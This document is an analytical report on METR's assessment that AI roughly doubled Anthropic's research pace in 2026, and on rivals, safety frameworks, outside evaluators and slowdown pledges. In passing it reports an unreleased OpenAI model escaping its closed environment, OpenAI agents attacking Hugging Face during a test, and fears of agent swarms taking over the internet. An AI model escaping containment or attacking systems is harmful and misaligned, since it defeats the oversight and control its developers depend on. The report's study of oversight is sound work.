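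The calculation so far holds the supply of chips fixed. A fuller version of the model adds the feedback loop through revenue and chips that Anthropic's critics describe. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is self-evidently already at work in individual companies. But AI companies still fund much of their spending with investors' money, so the strength of this second loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

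## How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The estimates so far start from single tasks, lines of code or economists' assumptions and work up to the pace of research. Another approach is to start from the finished models and check whether they now improve faster than they used to. The most thorough attempt to do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. (R&D stands for research and development.)

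Most of the METR staff who worked on this question concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the increase.

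### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, reports that the material Anthropic gave METR included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficient the training methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two employees, whom METR considers the company's best-informed researchers on this question, met the evaluators often, collected data for them and commented on their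 analysis.

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR's conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic's records and what its staff told METR. An error in those records could have carried over into METR's estimates, though METR had enough different kinds of records to compare them.

The unreleased models were the most valuable part of the access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August to September; and Model 4, in September to October. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so its timeline can include models that were never released. Outsiders who go by release dates miss these models. They would miss Model 2, for example, which scored 62.8% on a test of how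 well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Comparing two slopes

METR's main measurement of the acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR fitted lines to the scores of successive models and found that the number of points gained per year since October 2025 was 1.9 times the number before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

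*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph with Claude's help, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier slope was about 15 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to match the past year's gain, which is why METR describes the year as roughly two years of historical progress.

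METR calculates the acceleration by dividing the recent slope by the earlier one, so the earlier slope matters just as much. If Anthropic's models had gained 20 points a year before October 2025, the recent gain of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.45, compared with 2.9 if they had gained 10. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a normal pace.

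Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggests, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including them distorts the comparison. METR's choice between 1.4 and 1.9 therefore depends partly on how it judges other companies' training.

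The index also depends on an assumption about how difficult its tasks are. Once models score close to 100% on the older benchmarks, only harder ones can measure the differences between them, and whoever builds the index has to decide how much harder those are. The harder they assume the new tasks to be, the more points a model gains when it starts to solve them, so recent progress can look steep or ordinary depending on that assumption.

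METR tried various assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. These assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not this uncertainty about difficulty. Someone who saw only the index could reasonably believe that Anthropic's research had barely accelerated. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore depends heavily on its other evidence, most of which is not public.

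### A steeper trend or a single jump

Mythos Preview was a large step up from Anthropic's earlier models. A one-time jump raises that year's average gain but doesn't change the pace afterwards. Forecasts of next year's models therefore depend heavily on whether Anthropic's trend became steeper or shifted upwards once.

Mowshowitz concedes that one can still argue for a single jump from the public models alone. The unreleased models are evidence against it, because they kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR had scores for these newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

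With so few models on the graph, nobody can rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay found that METR's data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On the slopes above, that would mean a one-off gain of about 4 points plus about 25 points a year. The first year's total would still be 29 points, but the next year's would be only 25, which would still be a substantial acceleration over the old slope.

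### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power Anthropic uses to train models) did not cause Anthropic's speedup. This makes the acceleration more surprising, because growth in compute has always supplied part of each year's progress. Suppose, for illustration, that it supplied half of the earlier 15 points a year. If it still adds 7.5 points, everything else now has to add 21.5, nearly three times the earlier 7.5. METR had expected that overall progress could accelerate markedly only if some other input to research grew a great deal.

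One such input is AI labour, which METR guesses accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. If that is right, AI is responsible for about 11 of the 14 extra points a year on the slopes above, and without them Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. The 11 points are only the increase in AI's contribution. Its whole contribution must be larger, because Anthropic's researchers already had Claude Code for part of the baseline period.

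METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but it does not give the public a full list of them. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Better ways of training such models could have raised Anthropic's scores even if agents had done no research. But companies had been releasing reasoning models well before October 2025, so these models are unlikely to explain the whole change.

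Another researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. This is a plausible account of how AI helps, and it is what we would expect if the critics' argument is right. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions on its own, although there were some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

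### What Anthropic's staff report about themselves

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive. The Indian Express reported that by October, users of the best internal model put their average uplift at about twelve times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

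The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. According to Infobae, METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual uplift is not the same as company-wide acceleration. A few enthusiasts can also inflate an average. If five people answer 3, 4, 5, 8 and 40, the average is 12 but the median is 5. The March figure of four is a survey median and the October figure of twelve is a poll average, so the difference shouldn't be treated as a threefold increase.

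In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for providing little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the number of people surveyed and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even careful estimates of speed can overstate the gain in value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its own survey, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI tools but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. A researcher who writes three analyses in the time of one has tripled their speed, but they would usually have had good reason to skip the other two. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they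 expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubted the size of even these gains.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines what the March figure would mean. Redwood notes that Anthropic said it took the estimate seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast, not only at writing code but also at thinking, writing and holding meetings. Redwood's author considered a speedup this large very unlikely for the models of the time, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

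METR's assessment makes a fourfold gain look less far-fetched by the autumn. If labour and computing power contribute equally to progress, four times the labour gives twice the pace, about what METR found. Twelve times the labour would give about 3.5 times the pace, above even METR's upper figure. The assumption of equal contributions is too crude to establish Anthropic's true uplift, but it suggests that the October polls are far too high. Redwood's researchers may have estimated too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

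METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports. He used the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported in June to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. All the economic models he tried gave that result. But he had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful given Anthropic's own caveat about the figure. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him.

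### Beyond well-specified tasks

METR restricts its estimate to well-specified tasks because the index measures those. It is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer work. The reasons it gives that its figure may be too high include the index's focus on verifiable tasks, the slow early growth, and the possibility that METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar complaint about benchmarks in general. He argues that tests a machine can grade favour clear-cut tasks, so they overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, including research. This would inflate METR's ratio only if the exaggeration grew between the two periods. If an index exaggerated progress by half in both periods, the exaggeration would cancel when METR divided one slope by the other.

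Naam believes it is growing. He reports that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete increased far more slowly than an extrapolation from benchmarks would predict. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published comparable figures. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at everything, but it doesn't conflict with what METR concluded about well-specified tasks.

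The estimate could also be too low. METR notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, which a single line fitted to the whole year would partly hide. If Anthropic automates more of its research, the pace could rise further.

That last possibility depends on whether bottlenecks slow progress. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, better algorithms, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It inferred a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

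This is a warning, not a forecast. A shortage of chips can slow research without stopping it, and a bottleneck that does not appear in the first year may still appear in the second. Mowshowitz goes much further than METR, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's research index. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to delegate than the earlier ones. People will probably keep tasks without clear tests the longest, so the end of 2027 looks early, though still quite possible.

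### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Some of that evidence was so sensitive that METR found it hard to describe what was missing. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

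The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes the evaluators. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's knew quite how to combine them. The hidden evidence may therefore not be stronger than the published evidence, although Mowshowitz believes METR implied that it is. The full report would probably let readers narrow the range somewhat, but it might not settle the question.

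Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, although it was still weighing the pros and cons.

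His safety argument deserves to be taken seriously, particularly by critics who fear that Anthropic's advances spread to its rivals. Someone who wants a slower race can't consistently demand that the company publish its best methods. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to a given passage. A description of a training method would obviously help a competitor, but it is harder to see how a competitor could use a bare estimate of how much faster one stage of training had become.

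Governments could obtain the evidence without giving it to rivals. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to read the whole report. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise. METR saw more of how Anthropic builds its models than any other outside group had.

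### Anthropic's own estimates and its policy threshold

Anthropic had published its own estimates before November. Most of those in the table reached the public second-hand or in fragments. The figures from the private report come from Brinsa, the Opus 5.5 figure from Mowshowitz, and the Haiku 5.5 figure from Infobae.

| Statement | How many times faster |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
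| Anthropic's August Risk Report, private version | just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |

The figures differ partly because they cover different models and dates. The August report, for instance, describes the situation on 15 July, so it omits models that Anthropic finished later. The difference between the report's public and private versions is harder to excuse. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and it left that out of the public version.

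METR reviewed both versions and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two.

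In May, METR had already found that the February edition of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey.

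The wording matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

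Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, was more definite after the November assessment. She wrote that, based on her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Her conclusion seems reasonable if METR's central estimate of about two is right, but it would be much harder to defend if the figure is 1.3, which METR also considers possible.

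A threshold like this gives the company a lot of discretion unless the policy specifies what to do when the measurement is uncertain. Because estimates range from 1.3 to 3, Anthropic could report for months that it had not crossed the threshold while METR reported that it probably had, and both could be acting in good faith. An early warning would work better if the company had to act once a crossing became plausible, which by METR's account had happened by July.

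Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want both a high figure, which would support what it tells investors in its prospectus about closing the loop, and a low one, which would postpone whatever its Responsible Scaling Policy requires. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security steps.

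## What rivals copied, and what they would have done anyway

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. Judging the bet on coding agents requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had chosen differently, which depends mostly on other companies. The bet added little to the race if they would have built the same agents at the same time, and the race to the top added little to safety if they would have adopted the same safety practices anyway.

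### Faster than what?

There are at least three alternatives to consider, and people who argue about Anthropic often switch between them without saying so.

The most drastic comparison is with a world in which nobody founded Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where several of them had already worked on code. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish co-wrote *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They could well have built coding agents there. The industry would then have had one fewer competitor, and one fewer company trying to set an example on safety. Amodei (2026) uses this comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to explain why he helped start the company. He thought the total risk from AI could be lower with a careful developer than without one.

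In a less drastic alternative, Anthropic exists but sells something else, such as software for reviewing contracts. It would still have needed a frontier model, and such models learn to program from the code in their training data, so its engineers would have had coding agents of some kind, though probably later and less capable ones. The company would have lacked the income from programmers and their constant reports of what the agents got wrong. Its rivals would have had less proof that customers would pay for coding agents. This comparison tests the bet most directly because it changes little besides the product. It also allows someone to object to the bet without objecting to Anthropic's existence.

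Anthropic could also have trained the same models for code and kept the agents for its own staff. Its engineers would have had much of the same help, since speeding up internal research requires a strong model but no customers. But the company would have lost the revenue, outside feedback and pressure on rivals that come from selling a product. Without that revenue, it would have struggled to pay for chips, and its internal advantage might not have lasted. Outsiders would also have known less about how far the automation of AI research had gone.

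Evidence about whether rivals were responding to Anthropic's coding agents matters a great deal if the main danger is faster research across the industry. It matters less if the main danger is faster research inside Anthropic, because the decision to sell the agents would then have mattered mostly for the computing power it paid for.

### Coding agents before and after Claude Code

Claude Code was neither the first AI coding product nor the first coding agent.

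| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types |
| August 2021 | OpenAI offers outside developers access to Codex, the model behind Copilot |
| March 2024 | The start-up Cognition shows Devin, an agent that works on whole programming tasks |
| December 2024 | Google announces Jules, an agent that fixes bugs |
| February 2025 | GitHub previews an agent mode for Copilot; Anthropic previews Claude Code later that month |
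| April–May 2025 | OpenAI releases a Codex agent for the terminal, then one that runs in the cloud |
| June 2025 | Google releases Gemini CLI, another terminal agent |
| August 2025 | xAI releases a Grok model made for coding agents |
| October 2025 | OpenAI sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

Three companies had already shown agents, so rivals didn't need Claude Code for the idea. They do seem to have copied its interface. Claude Code ran in a terminal, a plain text window, and OpenAI and Google both released terminal agents within about four months. But this is weak evidence that their research priorities changed, because one person had built the prototype of Claude Code in a month, and a large company could copy the interface about as quickly. The models inside these agents take much longer to train, so OpenAI and Google must have been training theirs to program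 well before Claude Code's release in February 2025.

Counting from Claude Code's release also misses some of Anthropic's influence. GitHub had offered Claude in Copilot since late 2024, and Cursor's users were paying to use it too. Before Anthropic had a coding product, competitors could already see that programmers liked its models.

Evidence of motive is more useful than the order of releases for judging what rivals would have done anyway. OpenAI's interest in automated research predates Claude Code. In July 2023 it announced a team that would try to build an automated researcher to work on alignment. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs, partly to track how well models could work on their own. In autumn 2025, when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gave target dates for a research "intern" and a full automated researcher, The Information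 wrote that companies like OpenAI had long wanted AI that can improve itself. OpenAI later announced that it had met the first target by September 2026, as measured by its own tests. Its "intern" can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Google also had its own reasons. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged the staff working on Gemini to use Google's own AI more for coding, as part of a final race to human-level AI. He wrote this the same month Anthropic previewed Claude Code, too early for the product's success to have influenced him.

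The best evidence that Anthropic changed a rival's plans came a year later. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI intended to cut back on side projects and concentrate on coding and business customers, where Anthropic had been doing especially well. OpenAI had been selling coding agents for almost a year by then. When a company moves people and chips towards a product it already sells, it is probably responding to a competitor's success, although OpenAI might have noticed the same demand among its own customers.

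The bet therefore probably had little effect on whether rivals built coding agents, and more effect on how much they invested in them. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would otherwise have taken to make the same shift, but a delay of months seems more likely than one of several years, because OpenAI already had the models and the customers and wanted to automate research.

Anthropic could also have sped up the industry by producing better models than anyone else. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd was unsure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether the company was advancing the frontier or catching up with OpenAI. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two, but when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, which allows comparison with other companies' models, it was roughly on the existing trend. Catching up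 wouldn't advance the frontier directly, but it would give OpenAI a reason to move faster.

The effect on revenue is clearer. By Todd's figures, the frontier companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's grew about tenfold. OpenAI kept growing so quickly that Anthropic could hardly have taken all its customers from OpenAI, so much of the money must have been new to the industry. That money increased what AI companies could spend on chips. Another company might have earned some of it later, but the bet on code seems to have brought it in sooner.

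### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta and xAI with their own frameworks in February 2025. All of them tie the precautions a company will take to tests for dangerous capabilities. Judging by the dates alone, the race to the top is working as Anthropic hoped.

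But other groups also pushed for these policies. METR's researchers had helped to develop the idea, and the British government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its international summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI released theirs just before that deadline, so the governments' request explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. OpenAI's framework came soon enough after Anthropic's that imitation or rivalry probably played some part. Anthropic contributed by showing early on that a company could publish such a policy and stay competitive, which made it easier for governments to ask others to do the same.

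Companies can also copy exceptions to each other's safety commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them, and OpenAI put a similar one in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may have arrived at the idea independently, because any company that fears losing to a careless rival would want such an exception. Either way, with both clauses in place, each company's safeguards depend partly on the other's.

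Anthropic then weakened the most demanding part of its policy, the original commitment to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while others continued.

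Under this condition, neither of two evenly matched companies has to stop, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest when competition is close. Raemon had already doubted that Anthropic would ever be far enough ahead to slow down.

Defenders can point out that version 3 also built the policy around regular Risk Reports and published safety plans. METR found serious faults in those reports, but only because Anthropic had written them and let METR read the private versions. Outsiders lost a promise that Anthropic might not have kept under pressure, and gained information. Still, the race to the top is supposed to raise rivals to the careful company's standard, and Anthropic gave up its own standard on pausing because its rivals had not matched it.

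### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before, arguing that democratic governments must decide the rules and that no single company should set the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

By the end of July the two companies sounded much more alike. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the letter, which Clark reprinted in full in *Import AI 467*, they warned that AI capabilities might soon grow too fast for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling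 the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but none promised that their own company would slow down.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped word the letter and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials, so he held this view at least six weeks before Amodei's September essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. This was the largest slowdown by any frontier company up to that point, and OpenAI made it in response to its own accident rather than Anthropic's example.

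In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which he took as a warning for every developer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

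He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then could hardly act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers had models worth studying and could make good use of an extra year or two. The argument is plausible, but it means the best time to slow down comes when models are already dangerous and companies have the most to lose by waiting.

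His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, and this was the only step he committed Anthropic to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

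Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. This is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic on safety, because he was answering a specific proposal and promised to match it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about automated research, which happens inside the companies.

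Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also offered support, but the governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Even without China, agreement among the companies was difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article expected him to find out how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a pace.

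### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. McCandlish has said this arrangement is separate from the acceleration study METR published in November, according to KSL.

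OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

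Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI didn't mention that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed in late September. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

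Other researchers objected to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. The restrictions matter because employees often know about problems that no document mentions. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

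Anthropic's terms look more generous, though Mowshowitz thinks neither company has provided the full access it promised. He notes that even a company with nothing shameful to hide has valuable methods to protect. So the pledge had a real effect at both companies, but OpenAI copied much less of it than Altman had announced.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the group's own agreement with OpenAI, warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms describe access in some detail but give less detail about influence. An evaluator can report a serious problem but cannot stop a training run.

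### Anthropic's own slowdown

On 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the extra time had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

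Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic's most direct step on automated research is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits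 would total 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make them 1.3 times as fast, the work they do in 14 days with the old one would take about 11 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back only about three days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose two to three weeks. A 14-day wait therefore barely slows research. It is more useful as time to examine a new model before it starts to influence its successor, if Anthropic's staff and evaluators use it for that.

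A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and wanted companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new level of capability. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt it competitively. They did not copy the waiting period, but the two companies were now competing partly over whose plan for limits was better, which is at least a weak form of the race to the top.

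### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

METR's researchers were still collecting data when Amodei called for a slower pace, and they found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. News reports paired his call with this finding, and to critics Anthropic seems to be asking everyone to slow down while it speeds up.

The timing weakens the charge. Models that finished training in September and October resulted from decisions made before the essay, so METR's figures can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. In September, Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, which he thought would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down. Since June, Anthropic has argued that a company that stops alone mostly changes who is in the lead.

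The events of that autumn give this reply some support. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI paused its most capable models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the month Anthropic had planned for its next pretraining run. Neither company waited for the other. But these releases depended on earlier training, so they don't prove that a longer pause by one company would have had no effect on the other.

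The same events weaken the stronger claim that no company can slow down alone without badly damaging its business. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone within a few months, and both stayed at the frontier. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price the week before, were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic could probably have taken similar steps in the summer, when, by Amodei's own account, AI had already begun to advance much faster.

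Amodei has other objections to stopping besides the lack of coordination. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks people would lose the benefits of AI and partly because he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Without that answer, it is hard to know how much of Anthropic's speed is a response to its rivals and how much it would choose anyway.

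Amodei concedes the critics' main point about competition. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff. The evidence from its rivals suggests that the bet on code brought forward investment in coding agents, probably by months. It also suggests that Anthropic's example led to somewhat earlier safety frameworks and a limited form of outside inspection.

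The 14-day wait restricts only what Anthropic's own researchers do with a new model. It doesn't affect the income from coding agents or the pressure that the agents' success puts on other companies. The pause in releases could ease that pressure, because OpenAI and Google have less reason to rush out a model when they don't expect a new Claude the following week.

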